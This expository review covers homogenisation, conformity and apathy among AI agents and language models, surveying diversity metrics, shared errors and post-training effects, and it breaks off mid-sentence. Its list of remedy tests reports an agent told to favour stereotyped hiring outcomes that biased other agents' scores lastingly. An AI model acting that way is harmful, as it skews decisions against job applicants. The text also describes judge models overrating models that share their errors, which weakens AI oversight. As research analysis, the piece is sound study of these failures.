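# Conformity and apathy among AI agents, and whether the remedies withstand homogenisation

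## What homogenisation, conformity and apathy mean, and how they are measured

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in what a set of models, agents or people produce or believe. Artificial intelligence can cause it when one system gives the same answer to millions of users, when systems from different companies give nearly the same answer, or when programs that exchange messages drift towards a single opinion. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists six names that researchers have given the problem since 2020, including "algorithmic monoculture", "outcome homogenization" and "artificial hivemind". Conformity and apathy are related failures within groups of AI agents. An agent conforms when it changes its stated answer towards what it sees others say, and is apathetic when it fails to respond, update, object or put in effort.

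### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) distinguishes two later stages, fine-tuning on smaller datasets and an adjustment towards human preferences and safety requirements. Everything after the first stage is usually called post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Then, in the simplified account of *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the model writes two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and further training shifts the model towards answers like it. In some versions, another language model picks the better answer.

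A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different answers. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Lowering it favours the likeliest words, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. If three candidate words have probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, the leading word rises to about 97 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 59 per cent at temperature 2.

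The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Most of the agents relevant here are language models run in a loop by ordinary software, which supplies instructions, memory and tools and feeds the results back as new prompts. In a group, each agent's prompt includes text written by the other agents, and this is how they influence one another. The agents may all run on one model with different instructions, or they may run on several models, in which case they form a mixed-model group.

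### Monoculture as an older idea

In farming, a monoculture is a stand of one crop that a single disease can ruin. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and showed that this can cause harm even without a shock that, like a crop disease, affects them all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every user. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the second candidate on the list. If that firm made its own list, it would get its first choice whenever the two lists had different candidates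 at the top. The model assumes that in those cases a list's first candidate is better on average than its second, and that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. It follows that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both relied on their own judgement.

The theorem shows that such a loss can occur, but not how large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

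*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) shifts the focus from firms to the applicant whom every firm rejects. It also extends the term monoculture to systems that are similar, though not identical, because they share training data or an underlying model. Its measure divides the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each fail 20 per cent of applicants independently, all three will fail the same person in 0.8 per cent of cases. If all three actually fail 4 per cent of applicants, the ratio is 5. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing an underlying model raised it only sometimes, depending largely on how developers adapted the model to each task.

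### Alike beforehand, alike through contact, or untouched by contact

Agents in a group may give similar answers because they were alike before they met or because they influenced each other. In a third kind of group, the agents have no effect on one another, yet the group can look like a settled community. These cases need different remedies. More varied models would help where the agents were already alike, but would help less where each agent copies its neighbours. Neither more varied models nor less copying will make agents respond to each other if they ignore what they read.

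Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty of telling influence from prior likeness with a question parents ask: if Joey jumped off a bridge, would his friend Ian jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. The two might have become friends because both like jumping off bridges. Or both might be on a bridge that is falling down. An onlooker would see both jump in all three cases, but restraining Joey would stop Ian only in the first. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot in general separate influence from likeness when the trait that brought the friends together is hidden. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his own trait and, because the two are friends, of Ian's. Ian's trait affects what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour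 even if neither influences the other.

All of these patterns occur among AI agents. On Chirper.ai, a social network of language-model agents, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow agents who were already similar to them when the link formed, so some of the similarity preceded any contact through that link. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents first joined neighbours who wrote in a similarly gendered way and later adjusted to them. Influence also appears in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), where other people's opinions predicted a model's change of answer more strongly than they predicted a human participant's in 11 of 12 comparisons, 8 of them statistically significant. The case of no influence comes from Moltbook, a social network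 for agents only, where *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing and that agents hardly reacted to feedback or to each other.

This experiment is easier to run with agents than with Ian and Joey, because a researcher can run the same model from the same starting prompt with and without the others' messages. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, mostly studied groups of three model instances that conversed with no set topic for up to 1,000 rounds, but they also let a single model continue from its own output. Like the groups, the lone model moved away from its starting point early on and then slowed. At least part of the narrowing in such groups may therefore happen without a partner, and researchers who didn't also test a model alone would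 risk mistaking it for conformity.

### Conformity and apathy as behaviour

Conformity is a change, so it has to be measured at two points in time. Ganesh and colleagues measure it at the level of the group. Agents score a piece of work, read a summary of each other's views and score it again, and the group has conformed if the variance of the scores has fallen. For example, if three reviewers give 2, 3 and 5 in one round and 3, 3 and 4 in the next, the variance falls from about 1.56 to 0.22. The mean stays the same, so the group has not polarised, which would mean a shift of the mean towards either end of the scale.

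Falling variance is an imperfect sign that agents are yielding to each other. In the code-writing task that Ganesh and colleagues used, the program under review changes between rounds, so reviewers may come to agree just because the code has improved. A stricter test keeps the question fixed and varies only how much of the others' answers the agent sees, or which ones. Even conformity measured this way is not necessarily harmful, since an agent also conforms when it gives up a wrong answer for the majority's correct one.

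Apathy, too, describes behaviour and implies no feeling. It can be judged by a standard from Li and colleagues, who look for adaptation in an agent's observable behaviour that sustained interaction has caused, beyond the drift the agent would have shown anyway. An agent can post and reply often without adapting in this way, for example by writing "good point" and then carrying on exactly as before, so counting messages will miss the problem.

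Conformity and apathy can produce the same pattern in a group's scores. Ganesh and colleagues call it inertia when a group's mean score changes less and less from round to round. A group will show inertia whether its members have reached a well-founded agreement, have all yielded to the majority, or have stopped taking in new information. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to introduce something that ought to change the answer, such as a planted error or a new fact, and see who reacts.

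### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count distinct words or short sequences of words to capture lexical diversity, the variety of wording. To estimate semantic diversity, the variety of meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

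Neither word-based nor embedding-based measures of diversity quite match human judgement. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered for the request. Word-based diversity correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63 and embedding-based diversity at 0.78. Language models told which differences count for each type of request reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small, with 11 people on each version of the question.

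A similarity score also needs a baseline, the similarity to expect without homogenisation. Two essays on tides, for example, resemble each other because they share a topic. Kong and colleagues compared their agents' discussions with Reddit threads of the same length on the same topics. The human threads moved further from their starting point, by 0.14 in cosine distance (one minus the cosine). The ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use takes chance as its baseline.

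Where answers fall into distinct options, an effective number is easier to read than a cosine. It is the number of equally common options that would give the same diversity as the observed shares. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, trace the idea to ecologists who wanted to count species without letting a very rare one weigh as much as a common one. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

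effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In a group where 80 per cent hold one opinion and 10 per cent hold each of two others, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and its exponential is about 1.9. Equal shares would give exactly 3. So the group has three opinions, but by this measure it is slightly less diverse than a group split evenly between two.

The formula treats all options as equally different, whereas the Vendi score accounts for how similar they are. It is calculated from a table of the similarity between every pair of texts, and depends on how many independent directions of difference the table contains and how evenly the texts spread over them. The result is an effective number, so a score of 5 means that the collection is as diverse as five completely dissimilar texts. If the two minority opinions in the example are paraphrases of each other, the score drops from 1.9 to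 about 1.65, the value for shares of 80 and 20.

The most common summary, the average distance between all pairs of texts, is a poor one because it barely rises when the number of distinct groups doubles in an already varied collection. If the groups are equally common and entirely dissimilar, the average is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, whereas an effective number doubles each time. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose true diversity ranking they had fixed in advance. They advise against average pairwise distance and recommend a measure called Graph Entropy, followed by a version of the Vendi score. The ranking of measures also changed with the embedding model, so similarity figures from studies that used different embedding models are not comparable.

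That advice is relevant to evidence already mentioned. Li and colleagues rely partly on average pairwise similarity when they conclude that Moltbook's individual posts remain diverse. Kong and colleagues use it to compare separate runs, though they also report a Vendi score, and in one case they found the measure misleading. Training a model to produce diverse output increased the distance between runs, but the transcripts showed that each run had become repetitive and often nonsensical in its own way.

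### When sameness is wanted

Uniformity is often desirable. Every model should name the same largest Spanish-speaking country, and agents that share a codebase need a common file format. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by what ought to vary. A mathematics problem allows different methods but only one answer. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country allows many correct answers, and a request for a riddle or for advice calls for different ideas or points of view. Sameness is undesirable in these last cases, whether one model gives similar answers each time (intra-model repetition) or different models answer alike (inter-model homogeneity).

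It is also a loss wherever agreement is supposed to serve as evidence. If three reviewers each miss a flaw one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten, and their unanimous approval looks the same. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that when companies have AI agents check one another's work, correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement. Agents that make different errors are therefore useful even on questions of fact, where their answers should agree.

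### Five tests of a robust remedy

A remedy for conformity or apathy can appear to work in a short trial with a few cooperative agents but fail outside it. To count as robust, it must pass five tests.

1. It changes meanings and not only wording. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature of the model Phi-4 from 0 to 2, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while the distance in meaning from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02.
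2. It lasts over many rounds. Conversations in the same simulations moved at first and then slowed, so a trial of a few exchanges may record only the movement.
3. It works when the agents share a model or share blind spots. Ganesh and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from mixed-model groups in code writing, hiring or peer review, because models from different families often overlook the same things.
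4. It survives growth of the group. Kong and colleagues varied the number of model instances between one and ten, whereas Moltbook has more than two million registered agents.
5. It survives pressure, either from a committed minority (agents that keep one opinion whatever the others say) or from users and training that reward agreement. In the hiring experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, a single agent with instructions to favour stereotyped outcomes biased the scores of the others, and the bias remained after the researchers had removed that agent.

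## How alike the answers of different models are

A mixed-model group benefits from its variety only if its models answer differently. The best-known evidence on this comes from open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put such requests to more than 70 models and concluded that the models converge on the same ideas.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

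Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and had GPT-4o pick out those that allow many good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries. About 58 per cent of them ask for creative writing and 15 per cent for ideas. For the main experiment, the researchers used 100 queries that people had confirmed to be open-ended, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model at temperature 1. They report detailed results for 25 of the models.

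When a model answered the same query 50 times, its answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81. Both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

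The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model.

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

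Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers. Jiang and colleagues compared these with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The scores matched the average human rating less closely when people rated the answers as similarly good or disagreed about them. They infer that these models do not account for the possibility that several answers are equally good. Some of the weaker match would occur with any imperfect scorer, though, because scoring errors matter more when the answers differ little in quality.

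### One river, not two clusters

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models and collected 750 answers. They also re-analysed 2,150 answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, which came from 43 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), not the 25 models behind the famous plot.

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings can mislead because it discards most of the differences between texts. Across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variance. Clustering methods that used many more dimensions nearly always found more than two clusters, but the number varied widely between methods. On the original answers, one method found 4 clusters and another found 44.

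As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compares time to. One answer can contain several comparisons, so the shares below can add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Comparison | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

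The weaver is therefore not a sizeable second cluster. But correcting the description makes the models look more alike on this request, since one image dominates instead of two. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute the shape of the distribution. They argue that the long tail of rarer comparisons matters because it shows that models can produce alternatives without a special prompt.

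The tail is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because much of it comes from answers that list several metaphors. Such lists make up 132 of the 750 new answers, and five of the 15 models wrote most of them. The effective number of comparisons is 6.2 across all the new answers but only 1.86 among the 617 that give a single metaphor, where the river's share rises to 85.1 per cent. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 never occur in a single-metaphor answer. A user who asks for one metaphor about time will therefore rarely get one from the tail.

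Answers about time are also unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen 11 other topics in advance, among them love, silence and food. Answers about time were the least varied of the 12 within single models, and the third least varied when the models' answers were pooled. The river's share is therefore a poor guide to how concentrated answers are in general.

### What similarity to expect

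The similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 have a different problem, which is that they lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with pairs of answers to different queries, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs share neither a topic nor a format, so even very varied answers to one query would score far higher. Jiang and colleagues now call these pairs a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

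As a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used the original data to estimate how similar two answers to the same query are when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When a language model sorted the answers to 15 queries by idea, the median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70, and 20 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When a clustering algorithm sorted the answers to 50 queries, the median was 0.72, and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about the same as the similarity between answers that express different ideas.

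Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for different ideas, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted them. But this test measured repetition within single models, so it is weaker evidence of likeness between models. Some excess would also appear in any set of answers that sometimes repeats an idea, including one written by people.

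Neither team has a human baseline for these queries, so we don't know how large the excess would be among people. The river metaphor for time goes back to Heraclitus, and a crowd of people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The finding about the 50 most similar answers also lacks a baseline. If all 25 models answered interchangeably, a random 50 of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 models. If the models' answers were completely separate, the 50 most similar would all come from one model. The observed number, eight, lies between these, and nobody has calculated what it would be for 25 truly varied writers.

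Jiang and colleagues showed that different models often give close and sometimes identical answers to open requests. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that similarity scores exaggerate how close the ideas in those answers are. They also found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model among the more recent models they tested, so repetition by single models has not declined with newer releases. Neither team showed whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

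### Models and people on the same questions

Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) cites that result and adds a comparison based on numbers, which avoids the difficulties of embeddings.

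Patel and colleagues studied the legal standard of reasonableness. The law often requires a "reasonable" delay or amount of notice without giving a figure. They wrote 25 questions about such standards, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the 500 people they recruited gave the reasonable amount, and the others gave the ideal amount. Each of 26 models gave the reasonable amount 20 times per question, under instructions to reply with a number and no reasoning.

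The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Patel and colleagues also measured the typical distance of an answer from the median. Of the 22 questions for which they list this figure, models were less spread out on 13, people were less spread out on 5, and the two tied on 4. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, the typical distance from the median was 75 dollars among people and zero among models.

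There were clear exceptions. On how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the typical distance was 60 days among models and 8 among people. The median answers were also far apart, at 90 days for models and 10 for people. Models allowed a longer wait before a criminal trial than people did (12 weeks against 6), and gave a lower figure for the share of profits a car maker could reasonably spend on extra safety features (5 per cent against 15). On questions like these, the models' answers lean in the same direction as well as falling in a narrow range, and using several models would not cancel out that lean.

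The comparison isn't quite even, because each person answered a question once and each model answered it 20 times. The models' narrow spread therefore reflects repetition within models as well as agreement between them. Studies of this kind also need to measure agreement the same way in both groups. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that an earlier study of 13 models used one statistic for agreement between models and another for agreement between people, so it couldn't show which group agreed more.

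### What models share and where they differ

A single similarity score also does not show which features of two texts are alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat for similarity of meaning and similarity of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings of form. A method that matches the two texts sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, although people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

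Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, from vocabulary to the use of headings. They had at least 30 usable answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated a normalised similarity:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average distance between two answers that one model gives to the same prompt. D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. If these distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, then N is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. N would be 1 if different models' answers to a prompt were as close together as one model's own answers, and 0 if they were as far apart as answers drawn at random.

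| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding similarity) | 0.905 |
| Content matched sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Emotional tone | 0.797 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.341 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

The models' answers therefore have similar content but different wording, and they differ most in how they begin and end. These differences are less useful to a group of agents than differences in content, because an unusual opening adds no new idea.

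N is better for ranking features than for judging how alike models are, and Qiu and colleagues advise treating it as a relative ranking. With the same models, N would fall from 0.75 to 0.33 if D_random in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.9. Embedding similarity has a high N partly because answers to unrelated prompts are far apart, the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original baseline. The average distance in meaning between models, measured directly, was 0.176, about 1.7 times the distance within a model (0.101).

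They therefore used the raw distances to study change over time, taking one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families of open-weight models. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Measured by embeddings alone, answers from different models became 10 per cent closer, but measured by sentence-level matching they moved 9.6 per cent further apart. The difference between models grew most, by 169 per cent, on the measure of stock closings. Part of the growing difference is therefore in each model's style, though the sentence-level result suggests that detailed content diverged as well.

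These trends are based on only 15 models, whose size and architecture varied from year to year. Most were fairly small, and Qiu and colleagues warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently. The researchers also tracked two training pipelines stage by stage, which gives some evidence about where the similarity comes from.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Shared metaphors would matter less if models made different mistakes, since one model could then catch another's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with published answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models that both answer correctly will agree, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched.

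On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

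Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were both more accurate. In the regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. A team of the best models from several companies may therefore share more errors than a team of weaker ones.

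Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answered 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and did so independently, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4 per cent, and in a third of those cases they would pick the same wrong option, which brings the expected agreement to about 65.3 per cent. If the models actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, CAPA divides the excess over expected agreement, 0.147, by the largest possible excess, 0.347, to give about 0.42. Where the data allow, CAPA also takes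 account of the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA values. This trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Using a different architecture did not appear to be enough to avoid it.

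Both measures assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so independent models may choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Differences in difficulty between questions can also produce agreement. Suppose that every model gets the easier half of the questions right and that each model is right on half of the rest, independently of the others. Each model's accuracy is then 75 per cent. Based on accuracy alone, two models would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 62.5 per cent of questions, but the actual figure would be 75 per cent. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly.

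Gorecki and Hardt asked in 2025 whether deployed models form a monoculture or a multiplicity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any answer depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one compares, so the size of the excess agreement in these studies is open to dispute. But tempting options would need to have a strong effect to raise agreement from a third to 60 per cent, and they would not obviously explain on their own why sharing a developer or an architecture raises it further.

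*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcome was already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This is not strong evidence of shared thinking, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50 per cent every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no knowledge. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

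### Shared mistakes in judging and hiring

Grading is less reliable when the judge and the graded model make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Even a judge from another company may not be independent, since it can make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

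Differences between models also helped when one model trained another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate the hiring problem that Kleinberg and Raghavan had treated in theory. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error does not explain all of the exclusion.

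When each firm could hire only one person, the results were more mixed. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired worst when they all relied on the same model. But the applicants hired in that market got jobs they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Firms did best when they chose only from five recent models, each from a different company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

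## Where in training a model's answers narrow

Researchers first attributed the sameness of models' answers to training on human preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reviews that earlier work. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. In 2024, O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the same stage. Newer studies that measure each stage separately suggest that much of the narrowing happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning or even pretraining.

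### The spread of answers after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an openly released family whose developers publish the model as it stood after each stage of training. All versions share one base model, which has finished pretraining but has had no post-training. The Think and Instruct versions then go through the same three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
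- reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. A group of versions called RL-Zero skips the first two stages.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories, and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the results as percentages of the base model's diversity.

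| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The answers lost more diversity in meaning than in wording. The average Vendi score of the 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

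Think and Instruct went through the same stages, so the difference between them probably comes from their data. Two models wrote all of Think's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, whereas Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered about 40 per cent of the variety that Think had lost, so fine-tuning can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. DPO then removed most of what Instruct had regained.

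Some of the lost answers were mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and worked out how much of the narrowing remained among correct answers alone. The share was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, but less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test. Narrowing among correct answers still makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gained 24 per cent from this method and Think only 0.4 per cent, although Think was already right 93 per cent of the time and had less room to improve.

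RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but it answered only 50 to 61 per cent of the same problems correctly, and its stories were no better than the base model's. It may have stayed varied partly because training changed it so little.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared training stages on the 100 open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues used. They sampled 50 answers to each query from OLMo 3 and from Tülu 3, a family built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The table shows the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same query.

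| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most queries already exceeded 0.7 after fine-tuning, and Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages add only modestly to the convergence. This is true of OLMo 3 but less so of Tülu 3. DPO reduced the average cosine distance between answers by 13 to 15 per cent in the OLMo 3 models and by a third in both Tülu 3 models. The later stages largely preserved the ranking of queries by how uniform their answers were, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

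A similarity of 0.7 is also weak evidence of convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas are typically about that similar. Fortier and colleagues did not run the base models on these queries, since base models do not reliably follow instructions. The table therefore can't show whether fine-tuning narrowed the answers or they were already narrow.

### Whether fine-tuning creates a model's favourites

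To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". The metaphors left out the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. One image clearly dominated for four of the five: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these images, so the model's tendency to use them probably came from pretraining.

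Next, the researchers added a single metaphor per topic to the training set. When it used the model's most common image for that topic, that image then appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic. Its average share across the five topics rose from 39 to 69 per cent. When the added metaphor used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not adopt implausible images from food at all. After training on a metaphor that compares time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of answers.

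Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Another of their experiments weakens the claim that it cannot introduce convergence. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time in a training set of about 1,000 examples, the model learned it from five to seven copies, less than 1 per cent of the set. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, many of them written by other models, so an image those models favour could recur thousands of times. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes to the training data as a whole. They also point out that models converge on many answers that never occur in the fine-tuning data, which repetition cannot explain.

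Base models from different developers showed similar favourite metaphors before any post-training. A base model only continues text, so the researchers gave three of them an opening to continue. The continuations were fairly varied after "Here is a metaphor about time". When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of continuations, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

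One explanation is that a base model has learned to continue many kinds of text, and the prompt determines which kind it continues. A bare phrase about a metaphor could come from a poem, a textbook or an online argument, while a helpful assistant's reply is a much narrower kind of writing. On this view, fine-tuning teaches the model to treat every prompt as the start of such a reply.

The evidence from base models has limits:

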